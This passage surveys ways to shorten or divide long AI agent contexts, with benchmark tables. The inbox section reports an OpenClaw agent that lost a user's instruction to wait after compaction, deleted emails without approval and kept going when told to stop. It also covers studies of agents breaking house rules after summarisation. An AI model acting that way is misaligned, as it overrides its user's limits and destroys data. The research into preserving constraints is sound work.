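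Lindenbauer and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, compared the two methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran SWE-agent, an agent program, with a limit of 250 steps. Masking kept the last ten tool results. Compaction summarised 21 steps at a time and kept the last ten steps in full. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the average cost of an attempt.

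| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

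Averaged over the five rows, the agents solved 33.3 percent with either the full history or masking, and 32.4 percent with summaries. Each score is uncertain by three to four points, so masking, the simpler method, did about as well as summarising. Both methods roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups.

The last row is an exception. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's solve rate fell by 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. The results table marks both drops as statistically significant, but the paper's text says neither method significantly reduced the solve rate.

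Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took 52 steps on average with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Qwen3-Coder's runs were 15 percent longer with summaries than with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to give up, but they didn't test this. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, masking instead made runs 13 percent longer. Writing the summaries increased the cost by up to 7 percent, partly because providers can't reuse cached work for text that is new each time.

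Masking needs some tuning. In OpenHands, another agent program, performance dropped sharply when the researchers kept ten tool results, and they had to keep 58 to match the performance of summaries. OpenHands leaves failed attempts in the history, so ten results may hold less useful information. The researchers also tried masking first and summarising only once 53 steps had accumulated, instead of 31. On 50 problems, this cost 7 percent less than masking alone and 11 percent less than summaries alone.

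Shortening the histories in Mittal removed the models' only working record, but a coding agent can usually recover a deleted result by reopening the file or rerunning the test.

### Clearing results and keeping notes

In September 2025, Anthropic reported gains from a similar method, which it calls context editing. Its main form clears old tool results from the history. On Anthropic's own test of search tasks, clearing alone improved performance by 29 percent. Adding a memory tool, which lets the agent write notes to files outside its context window and read them later, raised the improvement to 39 percent. If these figures are relative, a score of 50 would have risen to 64.5 with clearing alone and to 69.5 with both.

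In another of the developer's tests of its own product, which used 100-turn web searches, clearing cut token use by 84 percent and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have overrun the context window. Some of the benefit therefore comes from staying within the window, and isn't evidence that the model reads a shorter prompt better.

Anthropic's documentation for the feature, *Context editing*, recommends clearing old tool results for agents that use tools heavily and no longer need those results. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an Anthropic guide for programmers, covers clearing, compaction and notes together because developers can combine them. Notes depend on the agent's judgment about what to write down, just as a summary depends on the summarising model's judgment about what to keep.

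### Keeping old copies of files out of the history

Masking and compaction remove text after it has entered the history. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) tried to keep some text from entering. When a coding agent reads a file and then edits it, the copy in the history is out of date. The agent may then base an edit on lines that no longer exist, or read the file again and add a second copy. In one set of runs by Claude Sonnet 4, 834 of 3,207 file reads (26 percent) were repeats.

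With CORVUS, reading a file adds only a short marker to the history and puts the file on a list. Before each step, the software fetches the current version of every listed file and inserts it at the end of the prompt. In the six-step example, the agent would always see the current refund code, not the version from step 2.

The researchers, mostly at Amazon Web Services, tested this on 573 software tasks with four models:

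| Measure | Change with CORVUS |
| --- | ---: |
| Repeated file reads | 22 to 86% fewer |
| Steps per task | 5 to 37% fewer |
| Input tokens per task | 9 to 50% fewer |
| Length of the last prompt | 15 to 32% shorter |
| Tasks solved | −1.2 to +1.4 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the most. On one of the two task sets, its average number of steps fell from 45.0 to 28.2 and its cost from $5.27 to $2.62. Those costs match the full list price for every token. Customers who use caching would probably save less, because caching works well when a history only grows at the end, and CORVUS keeps changing the file contents in the prompt.

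Zheng and colleagues also compared CORVUS with older methods on 382 tasks, again with Sonnet 4.5. The agent took 41.5 steps on average with its full history, 45.8 with masking and 53.5 with summaries. The same unmodified agent averaged 45.0 steps in the earlier run, so the increase with masking may be chance. The larger increase with summaries is less likely to be chance, and it agrees with what Lindenbauer and colleagues saw in other models. The agent solved 39.9 percent of the tasks with its full history and 39.5 percent with summaries.

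Adding summaries to CORVUS cut input tokens by another fifth, but the share of tasks solved fell from 40.1 to 36.7 percent. The difference is 13 tasks, which may be due to chance.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

All of these tests count solved problems, and the agent rarely has to remember a restriction that someone stated in passing. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described a case in which an agent lost such a restriction. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an agent program that runs on the user's own computer, to an email inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's posts (reproduced in Willison, 2026), this had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails, and Yue had to run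 to the computer to stop it.

Goldman's (2026) Fortune report, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

The stated cause is also Yue's own diagnosis. Another user suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a post in which Yue replied that all such instructions Yue could find were already gone, but that one might have remained. A lost instruction also can't explain everything the agent did. Screenshots show it carrying on while Yue told it to stop several times within three minutes, and those messages came after the compaction.

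In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation under controlled conditions. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and the same kind of request. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with the summarising prompt that OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, but never approved a deletion.

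The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In one of those 30, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. Only 25 of the 100 sessions continued from a summary that kept the instruction to wait. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued in five ways, but they support Yue's explanation that compaction can cause this kind of failure.

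### Which constraints summaries leave out

The same team then tested 15 such instructions, which they call side constraints because they restrict how the agent works without changing its goal. Examples are "use metric units" and "don't send any messages on my behalf". They added one to the first user message of each 100,000-token history (220,000 tokens for GPT-5.4-mini), had a model summarise the history, and checked whether the summary still contained the constraint. The table shows the percentage of constraints that the summaries kept.

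| Summarising model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's main result is that 17 percent of constraints survive on average. That average includes two methods that don't write summaries, one of which keeps only the last five turns, and both preserved almost nothing. The open models that wrote summaries kept about 9 percent of constraints, and GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50 percent. OpenClaw's prompt, unlike Anthropic's, has a section for constraints and preferences, which made a large difference on tool use and research with GPT-5.4-mini.

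The chat column is probably too pessimistic, because Wang and colleagues built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summarising model could reasonably assume that an instruction in the first conversation applied only there. They also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent of them.

This seems to conflict with the finding that summaries do little harm in coding, but the two tests summarised different parts of the history. In Lindenbauer's test, the software always kept the original task word for word and summarised only the steps after it, so a restriction in the task description couldn't get lost. Wang and colleagues had the whole history summarised, including the first message.

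Several other things affected survival:

- **Length.** With 10,000 tokens of tool use, about 90 percent of constraints survived in the best case. The summaries hardly grew with the history. Those by gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt averaged 533 tokens for 10,000 tokens of tool use and 631 for 100,000.
- **Position.** With the same model and prompt, 36 percent survived from the start of the history, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the end. There was no U-shaped curve. Wang and colleagues think that closeness to the request for a summary is what helps.
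- **Kind.** Rules about procedure, such as always searching the web before answering, fared worst. Preferences such as metric units tended to do best.
- **Wording.** Calling a constraint important helped somewhat.

### A full history is not always safer

Wang and colleagues also measured whether a model obeyed the constraints, by having it choose between a response that followed the constraint and one that broke it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model chose the response that followed the constraint, for the histories of tool use. gpt-oss-120b wrote the summaries using Anthropic's prompt.

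| Model that answers | Full history, no constraint | Full history with constraint | Summary | Summary, then the constraint |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.5 | 45.7 | 59.8 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 99.4 |

All three models followed the constraint almost perfectly when it came right after the summary. When it came at the start of a full history, it helped gpt-oss-120b only moderately and the two smaller models hardly at all. So most of the loss occurred even without summarising, because these models made little use of an instruction 100,000 tokens back. The smaller models did better with the summary than with the full history, perhaps just because the prompt was shorter.

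Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a sharper difference, but with much shorter histories of a few thousand tokens. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. With the full history, no model broke the rule. After compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of runs. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 and 4 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

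Models broke the rule in 38 percent of the runs where it was missing from the summary, and in none of the runs where it was still there. The model that wrote the summary affected the violation rate more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88 percent to 23 percent and raised the violation rate from 7 percent to 28 percent. Repeated compaction also raised the violation rate, which reached 78 percent after four rounds.

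Violations rose by 50 points for house rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing someone's social security number. The approval rule in the refund task is also a house rule, so a model's training would not lead it to apply the rule unprompted.

### Remedies for lost constraints

Researchers have tested four remedies. The fifth in the table is so far only advice.

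| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the summarising model to keep every constraint | Wang and colleagues | On chat, survival rose from 1 to 25% and from 3 to 38% |
| Keep a separate list of constraints and add it after the summary | Wang and colleagues | 90 to 95% on the list, 93 to 96% obeyed |
| Put the rules back word for word after each compaction | Chen | No violations, compared with 30% |
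| Have the user restate the constraint | Wang and colleagues | Deletions in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 |
| Have ordinary software check each action against the rules | Nobody in these studies | – |

The second and third remedies, which both keep the constraints out of the summary, worked best. Chen's version added only about 47 tokens and didn't make the models overcautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the rule was somewhere in the full history. Chen also found that the rules survived if they were in the system message, the opening instructions that many programs never compact. Even with the rules in place, violations rose to 17 percent when a recent message falsely claimed that the operator had withdrawn them.

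Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to pick out lasting instructions from each user message and add them to the list. As they describe it, the model adds new constraints but doesn't remove old ones, so "Don't act until I tell you to" would stay on the list after the user had given permission.

Restating the constraint worked less well in the inbox than Chen's results suggest. One likely reason is that the summary could describe the task as deleting emails, so the agent received two conflicting instructions, followed by a message to keep going. In one session, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. Restating the constraint also requires the user to know that a compaction has happened.

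Anand (2026), in *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, recommends moving critical rules into software that checks every action and blocks any that break them. Anand, a consultant, offers no measurements, but the logic is sound for simple cases. For example, the deletion tool in the inbox experiment ran without any approval step. If it had required a click from the user, the agent could not have deleted anything unapproved, whatever the summary left out. This works only for rules that a program can check, and only if someone has written the check.

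The refund task is harder to protect than the inbox, because the approval rule comes from a design document that the agent opened with a tool. Masking deletes the rule once the document is old enough. The protected system message doesn't contain the rule, and a list built from user messages would miss it too. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 33 points when the rule had come from a tool result. A check that blocks forbidden actions by the agent wouldn't help either, because the agent is writing refund code, not paying refunds. The equivalent for code would be an automated test that tries to refund 600 euros without approval.

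The most practical way to preserve a rule is to copy it into a protected list as the agent reads, before the software shortens the history. As with repeating or marking a rule, someone must first recognise that it matters. The same problem arises when one stage of a task hands its results to the next.

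## Dividing the work into stages with separate contexts

Instead of shortening one long history, developers can give each part of a task its own context. A part then receives only what another part passes on, usually as a written hand-off. There are three common designs:

- In a prompt chain, a developer fixes the steps in advance, and software copies the output of each step into the prompt for the next.
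- With sub-agents, a lead agent decides during the work what to delegate. Each sub-agent works in a fresh context and returns a report.
- In a recursive language model, the long input stays outside the prompt. The model writes code that searches the input, cuts it up and calls a model on the pieces.

### Three hand-offs in the refund task

Suppose each phase of the refund task runs in its own context and begins with a 3,000-token hand-off from the phase before, and each hand-off keeps the approval rule with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Both figures are illustrative.

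| Phase | Hand-off received | Tokens added | Prompt length at the end | Length in one shared context | Chance that the rule arrives |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Reading | – | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 1.00 |
| Planning | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 85,000 | 0.95 |
| Implementation | 3,000 | 90,000 | 93,000 | 175,000 | 0.90 |
| Review | 3,000 | 25,000 | 28,000 | 200,000 | 0.86 |

The largest context falls from 200,000 tokens to 93,000. With steps of 2,000 tokens, the agent's total input also falls, from 10.1 million tokens to about 4.1 million.

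However, all three rewritings have to keep the rule. If each keeps it with probability 0.95, the chance that all three do is 0.95³, or 0.86. If the reviewing agent then applies the rule in 98 percent of the runs in which it receives it, the rule affects the review in 84 percent of all runs. A single agent with the full history does better only if it would use the rule in more than 84 percent of runs.

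Much of the loss comes from repeatedly rewriting the same rule. If the reading phase lists the requirements once and software copies that list word for word into every later prompt, the rule can get lost only when the list is written, so its chance of reaching the review is 0.95. Chen's remedy for compaction, which puts the rules back unchanged after each summary, works the same way.

### Prompt chains against single prompts

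Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, compared a chain with a single prompt that listed the same steps. The model had to answer a multiple-choice question, estimate how likely its answer was to be right, and decide whether to submit it or refuse. In the risky setting, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 8 and a refusal scored 0. Submitting an answer with probability p of being right pays off when:

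p − 8(1 − p) > 0, so p > 8/9

In the safe setting, a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, so even a blind guess among four options was worth making. The table gives average scores for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where 1 means every answer was right.

| Exam | Risky, one prompt | Risky, chain | Safe, one prompt | Safe, chain |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| MedQA (medicine) | −0.60 | −0.16 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
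| MMLU (57 subjects) | −0.39 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | −3.43 | −1.31 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The chain did much better in the risky setting and slightly worse in the safe one, where models lost points by refusing. Its scores in the risky setting were still poor, since a model that refused every question would have scored 0. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also did better with the chain on GPQA in the risky setting.

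A further test suggests that passing on less information at a hand-off can help. Passing on only the letter of the answer gave better confidence estimates than passing on the reasoning as well, and better final scores in 10 of 12 comparisons. A model may give too much weight to its own argument for an answer when that argument is in its context. The questions were short, so these results don't show whether the same is true of long prompts.

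Chains can also fail at the handoff between steps. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, a 2026 test of data analysis, had the model write either one program for the whole analysis from a single prompt or a separate program for each step through a chain of prompts. Gemini Flash 3 finished every run with the single prompt but none with the chain, because the second program always looked for a file in the wrong place. The single program avoided this problem because the model wrote all its parts together.

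*EffGen* (2026) reports the opposite result, based on its developers' own test of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Chains of three or four steps raised the model's success rate on research, analysis and programming tasks from 62.5 to 86 percent. Some of that gain may come from the extra computation that several calls allow.

### A prompt stored as a variable

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, proposed keeping the whole input in a Python session, where the model can work on it with code. The system works like this:

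1. Software stores the input as a variable, a named piece of data that a program can use.
2. The main model, called the root, receives the input's length, a short sample and instructions for reading parts of it.
3. The root writes code. It can search for words, print a passage, or cut the input into pieces and call a model on each one in a loop.
4. Software runs the code and stores the results in further variables. The root sees only a shortened printout.
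5. The root writes more code until it sets a final answer.

In the refund task, the root could split the 80,000 tokens of documents into 16 pieces and, for each piece, prompt a model to list every rule that limits payments. The approval rule would then be in a prompt with 5,000 tokens of text rather than 80,000. The model reads every piece, so the rule doesn't have to match a search term, but the root still has to identify payments as something to include in the prompt.

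The root could delegate the same 16 readings without code by writing out each instruction. That becomes impractical with thousands of pieces, whereas a loop needs only a few lines.

The researchers used four tests. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about software projects. BrowseComp+ consists of questions whose answers depend on several documents out of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model must sort nearly every entry of a list into categories and then answer a question about the totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all pairs of entries that meet some condition. The table gives scores out of 100 and average costs for GPT-5. The recursive system uses the smaller GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls. Depth 0 allows no sub-calls, depth 1 allows calls to an ordinary model, and at depth 3 the called models can make calls of their own.

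| Method | CodeQA (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp+ (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0, $0.13 | 0.0 | 44.0, $0.14 | 0.1, $0.16 |
| Compaction | 58.0, $1.31 | 70.5, $0.57 | 46.0, $0.13 | 0.1, $0.13 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0, $0.18 | 88.0, $0.44 | 36.0, $0.37 | 43.9, $0.69 |
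| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0, $0.11 | 91.3, $0.99 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.33 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0, $0.15 | 92.0, $0.51 | 58.0, $0.51 | 76.0, $0.39 |

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp+, but the input was more than 20 times too long for its context window, so the score isn't evidence of context rot. On that test and CodeQA, most of the recursive system's gain came from keeping the input outside the prompt. When OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, was given the input in a file, it did slightly better than the recursive system at depth 1.

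Sub-calls mattered more when the model had to judge the meaning of every entry. On OOLONG, they raised the score from 36 to 56. The test has only 50 questions, though, so the lead over GPT-5 alone amounts to about six questions. On OOLONG-Pairs, even the version without sub-calls far outscored GPT-5 alone. The answers there are long lists, which code can assemble piece by piece.

The ability to delegate wasn't enough by itself. When GPT-5 could make sub-calls but still had the whole input in its prompt, it scored 40 on OOLONG, which was lower than it scored on its own.

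### Where the recursive system struggled

Costs varied widely between runs. On OOLONG, the standard deviation at depth 1 was $0.85, about twice the average cost. A typical run cost less than a direct call to GPT-5, but some runs went on for a long time without finding an answer.

Instructions that worked for GPT-5 led Qwen3-Coder to make thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning. Qwen3-Coder also made more programming errors, and at greater depth each model it called could make errors too. Its OOLONG score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2. Small models without enough programming skill struggled, and some models submitted their plan as the final answer.

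Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also tried the system on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many dependent parts. It raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 percent, but the mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. Hints on how to divide the problems raised the overall score to 65.6 and the mathematics score to 32.0. The model evidently couldn't reliably find a good division by itself.

Some of the gain on such problems may not come from dividing the work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that the system often solved a task by writing ordinary Python instead of making sub-calls. When sub-calls were required, the model made dummy ones and still solved the task in its own code.

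### Independent tests in 2026

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with other models, using 20 questions and one run per condition. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test and model | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| One hidden fact, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| One hidden fact, Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
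| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 doesn't show that the recursive system read the list better, although Wang presents it as confirmation of the original result. According to an appendix, DeepSeek without the recursive system had found the answers but written long explanations instead of using the required format. Similarly, some of Kimi's losses occurred because it returned lines of code instead of an answer.

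The system could do little to improve simple retrieval, since both models already had perfect scores, and it made retrieval much slower. DeepSeek's average time on the hidden-fact questions rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. In one run at depth 2, the model answered a question about "magic numbers" in the text with the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on newer models. Its four tasks have inputs of roughly 100,000 tokens, short enough to fit in one prompt. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy and average cost. Mini-swe-agent is a simple coding agent that works with files and command-line tools.

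| Task | Whole text in the prompt | Recursive system | Mini-swe-agent |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Find the five people who meet several conditions | 58%, $0.69 | 44%, $0.66 | 42%, $0.32 |
| Find 15 memos that contradict other memos | 44%, $1.17 | 92%, $7.23 | 100%, $0.58 |
| Follow eight dependent steps through old program results | 94%, $0.65 | 76%, $1.47 | 88%, $1.02 |
| Find all pairs of programs that do the same thing | 44%, $0.78 | 2%, $7.86 | 42%, $1.34 |
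| Average | 60%, $0.82 | 53.5%, $4.30 | 68%, $0.82 |

The recursive system scored 2 percent on the program pairs because it used sub-calls to identify the purpose of each of the 200 programs, then divided them into groups by purpose. The researchers had included many altered programs with nearly the same purpose but different behavior, so each group still held too many candidates to compare.

On the memos, mini-swe-agent collected the facts into a table and wrote a program to combine them and find the contradictions. The recursive system also found most of the contradictions, but it cost 12 times as much.

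Weaker models gained more from keeping the input outside the prompt. GLM-5.3 averaged 9.5 percent with the whole text in the prompt, 27 percent with the recursive system and 42.5 percent with mini-swe-agent. These results support keeping the input outside the prompt for models that read long text badly, but they don't support recursion as the best way to do it.

### Deeper recursion and further training

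In theory, deeper recursion should help. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model with a fixed limit on recursion depth is no more powerful than one that summarizes within a single context, while deep recursion can solve harder problems. The proof concerns what such a system could compute if it made no errors. In practice, more depth helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs but lowered both models' OOLONG scores in Wang's tests.

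Training may make the method more reliable. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a small Qwen3 model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the recursive system, its scores on the long versions closely followed those on the short ones. Without it, the same model improved on the short tasks but much less on the long ones. They suggest the recursive system helps because a longer task only adds more pieces, and each call still gets a kind of input the model can handle.

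Two of the three researchers also created the original system, so independent replications would be useful. Their results show that code without any sub-calls did well on MRCR and GraphWalks. A short program can count repeated requests or follow links exactly, however long the list is, so models allowed to use code on these tests can get high scores without reading long prompts any better.

*Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) extends the recursive system with a chain of fresh root models that pass written notes to each other. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 87 to 92 percent on RULER and from 44 to 59 percent on BABILong. The comparison didn't equalize computation between the two methods, so the notes may not have caused the gains.

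### One agent or several with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried to remove that advantage by giving single and multiple agents the same limit on reasoning tokens. They also give a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents write from it. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives:

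I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context they came from. An agent with the full context could write the same messages and then continue as the receiving agent would, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than the receiving agent's.

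The exception is an agent that uses its context badly, so that it effectively uses only a part, C′. By the inequality, neither C′ nor M can hold more information about the answer than C, but either could hold more than the other. In the refund task, the full history always contains the approval rule. If a single agent would apply the rule in only 75 percent of reviews, hand-offs that raise this to 84 percent are better, even though they can't add information.

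The argument also assumes that the single agent has all the information the sub-agents have. Sub-agents that read different documents can together read more text than fits in one context window, and in that case no single agent has the full context.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of questions that require several facts. They compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, including a sequence of steps, parallel agents with different roles, and a debate between two agents. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the single agent and these three designs.

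| Reasoning limit in tokens | Single agent | Sequence | Roles | Debate |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the highest average at every limit from 500 tokens upward, but at 10,000 tokens it led roles and debate by less than a point. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, debate beat the ordinary single agent at every limit, scoring 45.8 percent against 42.8 percent at 10,000 tokens. The single agent's overall lead is therefore clear only against the sequence, the design closest to a multi-phase task.

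Under the same limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B used about 1,460 reasoning tokens on the harder questions as a single agent and about 4,470 in debate, yet the single agent was more accurate (27.1 against 24.4 percent). The comparison is less exact for the Gemini models because their reported token counts didn't match the visible reasoning.

Information also got lost between steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly as a single agent but incorrectly as a sequence of agents. In 23 of these cases, the right answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final answer. Single agents sometimes lost answers this way too.

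To test the exception, the researchers replaced some of the tokens in Qwen3-30B's reasoning text with random ones before it gave its answer. With 30 percent replaced, the single agent still led, scoring 24.3 percent to the sequence's 21.7. With 70 percent replaced, the sequence led with 22.5 percent to the single agent's 20.0. Adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences on similar topics didn't put the sequence ahead.

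This is weak evidence about long prompts because the questions were short and the damage affected the model's own reasoning, not a document it had to read. The exception is consistent with Pham's tests, where weaker models gained more, but those tests didn't control for the amount of reasoning.

### Which tasks divide well

A task divides well when a model can judge each piece without seeing the others and a simple rule can combine the results. Examples include sorting and counting list entries, and searching many documents for relevant passages. Translation was similar in Laban's experiments, where new sentences didn't change the earlier ones.

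Comparisons are harder to divide. Two hundred programs form 19,900 pairs. If software splits them into ten groups of 20, only 1,900 pairs, less than a tenth, are in the same group. To bring every pair together, the software could make a call for each combination of two groups, but that takes 45 calls and reads the whole text nine times. Extracting the important facts into one table takes less computation, but it works only if someone knows which facts will matter.

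An agent making a decision that depends on several requirements needs all of them in its context, but not necessarily all the text they came from. In the refund task, separate agents could each read some of the documents and list every rule about payments. The planning agent should then receive the complete list, because the approval rule affects the records, the permissions and the order of operations. Separate agents could write parts of the code only after the plan specifies how those parts fit together. Otherwise, the code may fail like the programs that looked for files in the wrong place.

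The reviewer benefits from a fresh context because it doesn't inherit the earlier agent's reasoning. But it should get the requirements directly from the list, not from the implementing agent's account of them. It could also read the original documents again, which would bring its prompt to about 108,000 tokens. If each reading missed the rule 5 percent of the time and the misses were independent, both would miss it once in 400 runs. Two readings by the same model probably tend to miss the same things, so the benefit would be smaller.
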